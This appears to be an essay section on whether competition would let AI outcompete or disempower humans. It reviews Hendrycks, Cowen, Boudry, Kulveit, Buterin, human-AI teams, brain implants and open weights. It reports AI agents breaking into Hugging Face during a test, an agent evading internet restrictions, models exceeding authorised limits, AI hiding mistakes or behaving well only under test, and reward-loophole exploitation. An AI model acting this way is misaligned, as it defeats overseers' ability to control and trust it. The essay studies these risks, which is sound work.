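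Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that it would protect people. Animals help others that can return the favour, but people would have little to offer an AI far more capable than they are. Animals also help their relatives. Under a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, this behaviour spreads if relatedness is greater than the cost to the helper divided by the benefit to the relative. Helping a sibling, with a relatedness of one half, therefore spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. AI systems are far more closely related to each other than to people, so Hendrycks expects this mechanism to turn them against us.

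Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete other groups, but Hendrycks argues that once people added nothing, a group made up only of AI would do better than a mixed one. He also doubts that superior intelligence would make AI moral. That would require moral truths that reason can discover and that are good for people, and AI would have to act on them. His argument that cooperation would not protect people is strong for a future in which they have nothing left to offer, but much weaker today, when AI companies still need customers, staff and electricity.

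### His remedies

Hendrycks recommends combining several safeguards because he thinks each can fail. Developers can reward good behaviour in training, but AI often finds loopholes. In a boat-racing game, an AI learned to circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, which earned more points than finishing the course. Developers can also add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and examine a model's inner workings for signs of deception.

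He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems and people that would act together against any AI that tried to dominate the rest. The group would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, or if its AI members conspired against people. He wants governments to regulate AI as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

The paper closes by proposing support for safety research, no legal rights for AI for the next several decades, and cooperation between companies and countries to end the competitive pressure, but not a ban on open models.

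### Who does the selecting

In his reply, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, had not built a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. Cowen wanted a model to include the fact that people recommend and reproduce the AI systems that please them, so AI will evolve to please people, at least for a while. He also wanted it to include the fact that people can set terms for AI as they do for employees.

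Employing an AI can be studied as a principal-agent problem, in which an employer cannot fully observe what a worker does and so ties pay to results. The right contract can produce the best possible outcome if the worker is indifferent to risk. A worker that dislikes risk will do less than it should, but often still a fair amount. Cowen adds that people might stop investing in AI if it did no useful work. These incentives only work while people control something that affects the AI's behaviour and can measure its results, and Cowen limits his point to "some while".

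People's choices can change the result in the earlier example. Suppose developers find and retrain some of the 30 new agents that hide mistakes. If they catch 30 per cent, 21 of the 210 agents still hide mistakes, or 10 per cent, so the trait has stopped spreading. If they catch half, the share falls to 7 per cent, and if they catch only a tenth, it rises to 13 per cent. Retraining makes the second term of the Price equation negative.

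Cowen and Hendrycks disagree partly about how much bad behaviour by AI people will catch. Hendrycks has good reason to expect them to miss a lot of it, because a capable agent could behave well whenever it detects a test. Volkswagen did something similar with software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a response to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Boudry (2025) explains their case to general readers in *The Selfish Machine*. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet most dogs are friendly because breeders select against aggression. Only blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces, tends to produce selfish creatures. Boudry regards AI as domesticated because people still control its reproduction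 by deciding which models to develop and release.

Boudry also doubts that competition between companies produces dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Nuclear power became safer as well, which he attributes mainly to public fear of radiation. He argues that even hostile governments would not want AI that might turn against them.

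These examples are less reassuring than they seem, because passengers notice a plane crash, but customers might not notice an AI that hides its mistakes, and some of the harm could fall on people who never chose the product. Hendrycks also cites aviation, but he credits its safety to regulators, who learned from fatal accidents. If he is right, the industry's record supports regulating AI rather than relying on customers to keep it safe.

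In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry concedes that domestication is imperfect, since dogs still bite and cattle still struggle in the slaughterhouse. He agrees with Hendrycks that letting superintelligent AI systems compete in a truly Darwinian environment could be very dangerous. He takes this route to selfish AI more seriously than the common argument that any intelligent system will seek to preserve itself because it needs to exist to reach its goals. The danger would grow if AI, rather than people, decided which AI to build.

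### How people could lose influence to obedient AI

Domesticated AI obeys its owners, but those owners compete with each other. Companies can replace their staff, and governments their officials, with AI that does exactly what they want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of society this way even if no AI ever sought power.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why the economy, the state and culture serve people at all, however imperfectly. People influence all three on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But all three also depend on human work and thought, and they think this dependence may protect people more than deliberate choices do. Most of us overlook this dependence because every society so far has had it.

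Companies produce what people want because people have money, most of which they earn by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. If AI did the work and wages fell, companies would have less reason to produce for people.

Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose ground to companies that didn't. Employers also have to follow minimum-wage and safety laws for human staff, while few such rules apply to AI. As people came to expect automation, they would invest less in their own skills, which would make them easier to replace.

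Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states provided schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI to watch and police the population would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. The closest existing example is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or similar sources and tends to depend less on its people.

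Oil income does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions may survive a new source of income. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the state, so their example cannot show whether democracy would survive if the state no longer needed them to do so.

Ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them, which limits the harm it can do. AI that can create, recommend and consume ideas would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out the same personality in other companies' models.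 Sydney has done little harm, but it shows that a cultural pattern can persist because AI reproduces it easily.

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence alone "relative disempowerment." In "absolute disempowerment," people also struggle to meet their basic needs because AI outbids them for land and energy. Companies may also stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive.

### How losses spread

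Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can damage one another, so people may not be able to rely on the state to protect them if the economy fails them, or on culture to restrain the state. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same and use the extra profit to gain still more influence.

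Protecting people from AI competition can also make them more dependent on the state. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income. Citizens could still buy food, but they would depend on the government's payments, and the government would no longer need their taxes. They would have lost influence over the economy, and the state would have more power over them. If the government also controlled AI-made media to protect them from manipulation, it would gain power over what they know.

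Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people have left, for example by tracking AI's share of national income and of major corporate decisions. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing revenue from AI, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and because countries that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't. Buterin likewise considers human control unstable. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

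The argument explains well why people could lose influence without any AI rebelling, so the comparison with domesticated dogs does not rebut it. It does not establish how fast this would happen or how much laws, habits and human ownership would hold it back, both of which depend on how people respond.

### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. When AI replaces workers, companies gain money and use it to replace more workers. But lost jobs can also produce strikes, new laws and new political parties, which would slow the process.

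Jedlička gives examples of workers resisting new technology. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, destroyed machines that threatened their livelihoods, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so he thinks they may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He also expects people whose jobs or emotional attachments depend on AI to defend it, and thinks the two camps could come into open conflict.

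Jedlička adds that beliefs can change events. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. In the same way, people who expect superhuman AI may act before it exists, and so delay, redirect or prevent it. He calls such a break in social life a "social singularity". He also thinks the European Union, with its strong labour protections, may absorb the shock better than the United States, while China's government can control both the technology and the public debate.

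His criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and propose ways to resist. But they mention revolt mainly to suggest that AI-equipped police could prevent it, and do not work out when resistance might succeed.

Jedlička's examples, however, show that people resist, not that they win. He says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance to AI has the best chance before AI can do people's jobs. But the harm may not yet be obvious then, particularly if wages are still rising.

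Differences between countries would slow disempowerment but might not stop it. Suppose two blocs have economies of equal size, and one restricts AI and therefore grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly. By the formula in the market example, its share of their combined output falls from a half to a third in about 35 years. The restricting bloc would have decades to change course or persuade the other bloc, but it would face steady pressure to give up the restrictions. Bostrom had the same worry about selection between countries.

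Jedlička does not rule out gradual disempowerment. He accepts that it could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it, and that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power. His paper gives reason to think a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely, but no way to calculate how much less.

### What AI companies have done

AI companies are a useful early case because they compete intensely and many of their leaders say they fear the result. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Hendrycks's argument predicts this kind of change, since a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful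 one.

Anthropic has also handed more of its work to AI. The company says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company later said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent six months earlier.

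The company produced these figures itself, using its own models to rate who led the work. People still supervised the work, and staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them. But if Boudry is right that AI stays tame as long as people control its reproduction, the share of this work that AI leads is one of the most important numbers to watch.

Yet companies have also paused work without waiting for their rivals. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, which suggests that agents can behave badly even when people choose and test them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's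 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got round internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

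These pauses are evidence that competition doesn't always override restraint. But each followed a visible failure that could have hurt the company itself, and the early ones were short. None was a response to AI doing a growing share of work. The pauses therefore suggest that companies will restrain AI that disobeys them, but they are weak evidence about whether companies would stop replacing people with AI that works well.

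Many employees of frontier AI companies doubt that their companies can solve this problem alone. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) describes *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July and signed by 1,324 of these employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Willison, they are concerned about intense competitive pressure combined with AI that speeds up AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but the request doesn't commit any of their employers to slowing down.

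## Whether assisted or modified humans could keep up

AI outcompeting unaided people would matter much less if people could keep up by using AI or changing their own brains. So far, only using AI is common. Brain implants exist but are slow, genetic selection takes a generation to have an effect, and nobody knows whether or when scientists will be able to copy a human brain into a computer.

### People working with AI

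A person with an AI assistant can beat a person without one and still do worse than the AI on its own. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. These figures are Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

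Teams of people and AI scored 0.46 above the people alone when the people were better than the AI, and 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI identified 73 per cent of bird pictures correctly, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 55 per cent and the team 69 per cent, so people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

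If this pattern holds, assistance protects people only for a while. Each time AI overtakes people at a task, a person's help is more likely to make the result worse. The wage ceiling then applies to aided people too, since an employer who can run the AI alone will pay a person only for what she adds. Compared with the AI alone, a person working with it got 17 more answers right per hundred in the bird task, but four fewer in the hotel task.

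Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, reaching 420 papers by October 2026. Teams of people and AI scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of people alone or AI alone.

The second figure is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone. It is not enough to conclude that teams are getting worse, because its margin of error overlaps with the 2024 figure's. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. The study included only peer-reviewed work, so its results probably lag well behind the most advanced AI.

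Better teamwork between people and AI could improve these numbers. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. In the 2026 data, teams that divided the work did better, although the teams may have differed in other ways.

Participants also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most of the studies left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better team results. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they did not. Experienced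 users may therefore do better than the averages suggest, but dividing the work with AI helps only while people are still better at some part of it.

### Human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of human-computer teams. The former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer and makes the final decision. Freestyle tournaments later allowed any kind of help. According to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the largest was a series of eight events between 2005 and 2008.

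Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a freestyle chess tournament in 2005. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method of working with a computer could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a worse method. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, a Chess.com post, recounts this and says that computers alone had overtaken human-computer teams by the mid-2010s, when people were "just adding noise".

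Some argue that humans still add value in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult chess programs. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the argument that people find mistakes in published openings, steer opponents into them, and compare several programs whose weaknesses they know. This takes a great deal of time, and the benefit would vanish in a field where speed counts.

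In principle, a human and a computer playing chess together need never do worse than the computer alone, because the human can always play the computer's move. The human helps only by recognising the rare positions where the computer is wrong, and these become rarer as programs improve. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, written by a veteran player, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth correspondence world championship by three points. Most top-level games now end in draws. The author expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade.

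If human-computer chess teams lost their advantage over computers alone in the mid-2010s, it lasted less than two decades after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. This is weak evidence for how long such an advantage would last in other fields. Medicine and law are messier than chess, which could keep humans useful for longer, but AI is improving much faster than chess programs did in the 1990s.

### When people become the bottleneck

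Work in a company also involves checking, and human checking can slow down everything else. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked developers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at that company from January 2024 to April 2026.

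Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase. He et al. estimated how much of this was due to AI by comparing each developer before and after adopting it, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is about a 1.5-fold increase from AI. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company also set no limit on AI spending, so an average firm would probably gain less.

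Other developers have to review each change before it enters the product. The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The company closed the gap mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also looked less closely, commenting on 21 per cent of changes, down from 39 per cent.

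Before the order, about 11 of every 100 changes had no human review. By April 2026, the company was producing 310 changes for every 100 it had produced before the order, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The number of unreviewed changes had grown ninefold in little more than a year.

The code did not obviously get worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these crude measures could miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands.

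AI made these developers more productive without replacing them, which counts against the bleakest forecasts for now. But the company reached its target partly by removing people from the checking, even though it did not want to give up control. Kulveit and colleagues describe this pressure on human oversight.

Using AI to help with code review may not relieve the pressure on developers. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for review were no less likely to struggle with the volume and pace of the work than those who didn't. Some firms have gone further, such as StrongDM, a software company that tells its AI agents that people must not review code.

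### Brain-computer interfaces

If people are slow because they must read, type and talk, a direct link to the brain might speed them up. A brain-computer interface records brain activity, usually through implanted electrodes, and software translates it into commands. Some devices also send signals back into the brain.

Investors and well-known technologists are backing efforts to link brains to machines. Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil has joined Subsense, which wants people to inhale nanoparticles instead of having surgery. He says he aims to merge the smartphone with the brain. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* announces an investment in a laboratory that is trying to pass much more information between brain and machine each second. Results in patients are far more modest than these goals.

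Engineers measure the speed of links between brains and computers in bits per second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking the right square out of 1,024 takes ten such answers, so someone who does it once a second conveys 10 bits a second. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits a second by moving a cursor with his thoughts.

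In 2023, researchers in San Francisco reported decoding attempted speech from a paralysed woman's brain at 78 words a minute. That is about 6.5 bits a second, assuming five characters a word and about one bit a character, before accounting for errors in roughly a quarter of the words.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimate that healthy people produce about 10 bits of information a second in almost everything they do, including typing at 120 words a minute. Brain implants have given paralysed people back much of what they had lost, but they have not made anyone faster than a good typist.

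In 2025 Paradromics, another implant company, reported a rate of more than 200 bits a second in sheep, which it measured by playing sounds to the animals and working out from their brain activity what they had heard. This shows that hardware can carry far more than 10 bits a second, but not that a person could decide what to say that quickly.

Zheng and Meister think the limit lies in the brain and predict that an implant would run into it too. But their estimate counts only deliberate choices, and an implant might capture something people can't easily put into words, such as a mental picture. That richer communication with AI would help people keep pace only if it improved the AI's work.

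### Genetic selection

Parents could also try to have more intelligent children by selecting embryos during fertility treatment. After doctors fertilise several eggs, a laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a score from the many genetic variants associated with higher intelligence. Parents would then choose the embryo with the highest score for transfer to the womb.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the gain in 2014. They assumed that the genetic part of IQ varies among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 7.5 points. The expected gain G from choosing the best of n embryos is

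G = 7.5 × k(n)

where k(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten embryos, which gives 11.5 points, and only 2.51 for 100.

Real scores predict much less than this. If a score explains a share R² of the differences in IQ across the population, about half of that variation occurs between siblings. The spread among one couple's embryos is then 15 × √(R²/2), since IQ has a standard deviation of 15. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points correspond to a score that explains half of all differences. The table compares their figures with the gain from a score that explains 5 per cent:

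| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains 50 per cent | Gain if the score explains 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.7 points |

Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selecting embryos with the genetic scores then available would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points. By 2024, according to The Guardian, a start-up called Heliospect Genomics was advertising a gain of more than six points, though it had a commercial interest in the claim because it was selling the service. Most couples also produce far fewer than 100 usable embryos, which limits how much they can gain from selection.

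Even the largest gain in the table would lift an average child only to a level that about one person in 20 already reaches. Shulman and Bostrom described a stronger method, in which scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the best embryo's stem cells, use them to make new embryos, and select again. They put the gain from five rounds at up to 65 IQ points. Scientists have made eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice, but not yet reliably in people.

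Both methods would take about twenty years to have an effect. A child conceived in 2027 would reach adulthood around 2045, while METR's time horizon grew roughly ninetyfold in under three years, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Genetic selection could help people keep up only if AI progress stopped or slowed dramatically.

### Brain emulation

The most radical route is to copy a person's brain into a computer. Scientists would have to map the neurons and their connections, work out how each one behaves, and run the whole system as a program. The copy could run faster than a biological brain, and people could duplicate it or keep a backup.

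Researchers have mapped very small brains. They charted the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986, but still cannot reproduce all of its behaviour from the map. In 2024 a large collaboration completed the map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simple simulation built from that map correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, but it fell well short of a working copy of a fly.

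A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. The raw images for a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, took up 1,400 terabytes. At the same resolution, a whole brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need roughly 1.7 billion terabytes.

A wiring diagram leaves out much of the chemistry that sets the strength of connections and changes them as a person learns, so better microscopes and more storage would not be enough to copy a brain. The methods used to make these diagrams also cut preserved tissue into thin slices, so the original brain could not survive the scan. Many people would first want an answer to the philosophical question of whether the copy would be the same person.

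### Buterin's case for merging with AI

In a 2023 essay, Buterin proposes these technologies as a way around a problem with human control of AI. He argues that a human who gives orders to a superintelligent machine is in an unstable position, because the human would be less intelligent and have less information. He also argues that wherever societies compete, those that let AI decide would outperform those that insist on human control.

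The machine might also take control itself. Buterin thinks that an adult who was legally the slave of an eight-year-old could, after a long talk, persuade the child to sign a paper freeing the adult. He concludes that people would end up as pets.

Buterin fears the power that a single global body would gain if it built or controlled superintelligence. Many rival AI systems could keep each other in check, but he expects such a balance to fail because an AI that improves itself could pull ahead very quickly. The share of Ethereum's network running the most popular software fell from above 70 per cent to below 45 only because people deliberately worked to reduce it, and no one could restore the balance in that way against AI systems stronger than people. Even a stable balance between those systems, he argues, would leave people as pets.

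The remaining option is to prevent superintelligence altogether. Buterin thinks only a world government could do this, because even small groups can experiment with a few graphics chips. Without such a government, he expects somebody to eventually build an AI that thinks perhaps a thousand times faster than people, so he wants people to become part of the superintelligence.

The first step would be software that lets a person and an AI improve a piece of work together, such as an AI version of Photoshop for artists. Brain-computer interfaces would follow, shortening each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps could include biological changes to the brain and finally brain emulation.

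Buterin also thinks that human feedback at every step would improve safety, because there would be less reason to leave high-level planning to AI that might pursue goals nobody chose. The plan would also give developers something to build, whereas people worried about AI usually tell them to stop. He has kept to this view. ForkLog (2026) reports that in February 2026 he criticised a project to create an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself.

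He wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work, since the devices would read and write people's thoughts. Open-sourcing the devices is different from publishing a frontier model's weights, but the two are connected, because a person whose memory or judgement relied on a closed model could lose part of it whenever the company, or a government with power over the company, switched off the service.

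In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen questions the first step. He points out that chess is highly competitive and computers play it far better than people, yet people still hold the world championship. They keep the title because the rules exclude computers and spectators prefer human players. Companies and armies have no such shared rules, so the example shows only that people can stay in charge where competitors agree to protect their role.

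The story of the child also assumes that the AI wants to be free. Boudry's comparison with domesticated animals suggests that it may not. Buterin's argument from competition is stronger because it holds even if every AI is obedient.

### Would the human part still matter?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, raised the main objection with Buterin in a 2024 interview. Someone who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build a plane around a bird, because the bird would only slow it down. Wiblin expects that a human brain would likewise slow down a superintelligent system. The competition that pushes people to adopt AI would then push them to drop the human part. He also thinks dangerous AI will probably arrive before the interfaces are ready.

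Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, while intelligence is partly the ability to deal with other people. Evolution adapted human brains to politics, deception and complicated social life. He added that developers already build the plane around a bird, since they train AI on terabytes of text and video that people made. But training on human data shows only that AI can learn from human culture, not that a living brain would improve each decision after training.

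Suppose an AI finishes a step of its work in one second, and a person takes 30 seconds to understand and approve it. The AI alone completes 3,600 steps an hour, and the supervised AI about 116. An implant could save time on reading and typing, but not on thinking. If the thinking alone took 10 seconds, the supervised AI would complete about 327 steps an hour, less than a tenth of what it could do alone. The person would have to make each step more than ten times as valuable to make up for the delay.

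People could instead approve only the most important decisions. That would restore most of the speed, but the AI would do nearly all the work and would probably decide what counted as important. The software company's developers made a similar shift when they approved more changes without comment.

Buterin conceded much of the objection, saying that competition might eventually select against human qualities. He cited *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of emulated people. In Buterin's reading, copies multiply until none can afford leisure. He asked whether only less and less conscious minds could then pay for the computers they run on. This resembles Bostrom's worry about copied minds.

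A law could protect merged people by banning AI that works without a human part, but Wiblin thought this would be very hard to achieve. Such a law also conflicts with Buterin's premise that only a world government could stop small groups from building superintelligence. If that is true, only a world government could force those groups to include a person in it. Merging therefore avoids the enforcement problem only if merged people perform at least as well as AI alone.

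A weaker version of the plan, in which better tools or implants help people even if they do not beat AI, is more plausible. In the earlier market example, a smaller growth gap between AI-run and human-run firms delayed the shift to AI by decades. If tools or implants narrowed the gap, people would gain that time to find better institutions.

Open source would not guarantee that assisted or modified humans kept control of themselves in the meantime. Nielsen notes that his browser is open source and he could in principle change it, but in practice he uses it as it comes. Only a tiny fraction of people have the skill and resources to modify such tools, so power would still pass to the toolmakers. He expects that letting everyone ask a superintelligent AI to rewrite the software would restore only some of the lost control, because specifying exactly what one wants takes great skill.

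### People who decline

Many people would refuse a brain implant or be unable to afford one. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix predicted at the TED 2026 conference that those who refused would soon change their minds. In an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), he compares the choice to buying a smartphone. He predicts that a colleague will get a brain chip first, and that eventually the advantages will be too great to resist.

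If Phoenix is right, competition would leave people little choice about being modified. An implant that their job depends on would be harder to give up than a smartphone, which they can leave at home. Modified people as well as AI would outcompete those who still refused, so premise 1 would remain true of them even if the merger succeeded. Buterin admits that such technology could give powerful people more advantages, and observes that access to ChatGPT already divides people into enhanced and unenhanced.

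Wiblin doubted that this would be so terrible. He had enjoyed his childhood, when adults he did not understand took care of everything, and thought he could adjust to living that way again. Buterin accepted that people differ, but noted that many rich people keep working when they could retire, which he took as a sign that they want their actions to matter.

Some unmodified people might live happily in a world that others ran, as children do. But children are safe because their parents love them and the law protects them, and most grow up to take over. Unmodified adults would remain dependent for life, with no way to insist on good treatment if the people or machines in charge stopped caring.

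## What open release adds to the danger

A ban on open release could prevent only the competition that publishing weights adds to what people already face from closed models. In an AI Frontiers essay, Aguirre warns mainly against releasing AGI but also predicts that AGI would greatly speed up the replacement of people even if its developers kept it largely under control. A ban on open release would not address that part of the danger.

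### Cheaper work and lower wages

Open release affects wages mainly by making AI cheaper. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026) described as the world's leading open-weight model. A month later the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reported in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも* that a million tokens (short pieces of text) of input plus a million of output cost 18 dollars with Kimi K3 and 60 dollars with Anthropic's Fable 5.

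Suppose 60 dollars' worth of Fable 5 replaces three hours of human work. That caps the human wage at 20 dollars an hour. If Kimi K3 does the work equally well with the same number of tokens, the cap falls to 6 dollars an hour.

Many American customers have chosen the cheaper models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. According to Uren (2026), it finds that 60 per cent of American token requests in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) gives roughly the same share for Chinese models alone among US companies in July.

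These figures cover only one marketplace, OpenRouter. The House committees think such data may badly understate the use of Chinese models, because companies can run open models on their own machines without going through OpenRouter. But JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) points out that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or the large cloud providers, which would make the true share smaller, and nobody knows which error is larger.

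Open models also account for a much smaller share of spending than of use. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that on a similar service run by the software company Vercel, open models handled 56 per cent of tokens in August but received only 14 per cent of the spending. A closed token therefore cost about eight times as much as an open one on average. Customers seem to use open models for bulk work and still pay for closed ones where quality matters.

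If open models disappeared, much of that bulk work would probably go to cheaper closed models, not back to people. Nine in ten Vercel teams that had used Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and more of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model. If closed developers halved the price of a given ability every six months, it would fall from 60 dollars to 18 in a little over ten months. On that assumption, openness brings the lower wage ceiling forward by less than a year. The effect would be larger if competition from open models is one reason closed developers cut their prices.

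### Copies that nobody can recall

A government could offset lower prices with a tax, but it can't take back published weights. The House committees compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress paid 5 billion dollars to remove from American networks. Models are harder to trace than radios on masts, because a company can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into other products without telling anyone where it came from.

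Developers already build on openly released models on a large scale. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, then Japan's largest model. A government programme had paid part of the cost. The model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The American Action Forum reports more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the platform Hugging Face. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards cheaply, for about 200 dollars in the case of Meta's Llama 2.

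For an open model, an order like the one that took two of Anthropic's closed models offline would reach only the developer and perhaps the larger hosting companies. Open release therefore increases the risk of any harm that depends on people being unable to switch an AI off. Developers also can't retrain copies they no longer hold, which removes one check on selection pressure.

But a copy keeps only the abilities it had when it was published, plus whatever users add through further training and better tools. A government could still enforce a later pause on training new frontier models, since that takes large data centres, but it could not reduce the abilities available to everyone below those of the best model already published. Open release therefore makes part of premise 3 true, because society can no longer go back to weaker AI, but it does not commit society to building stronger AI.

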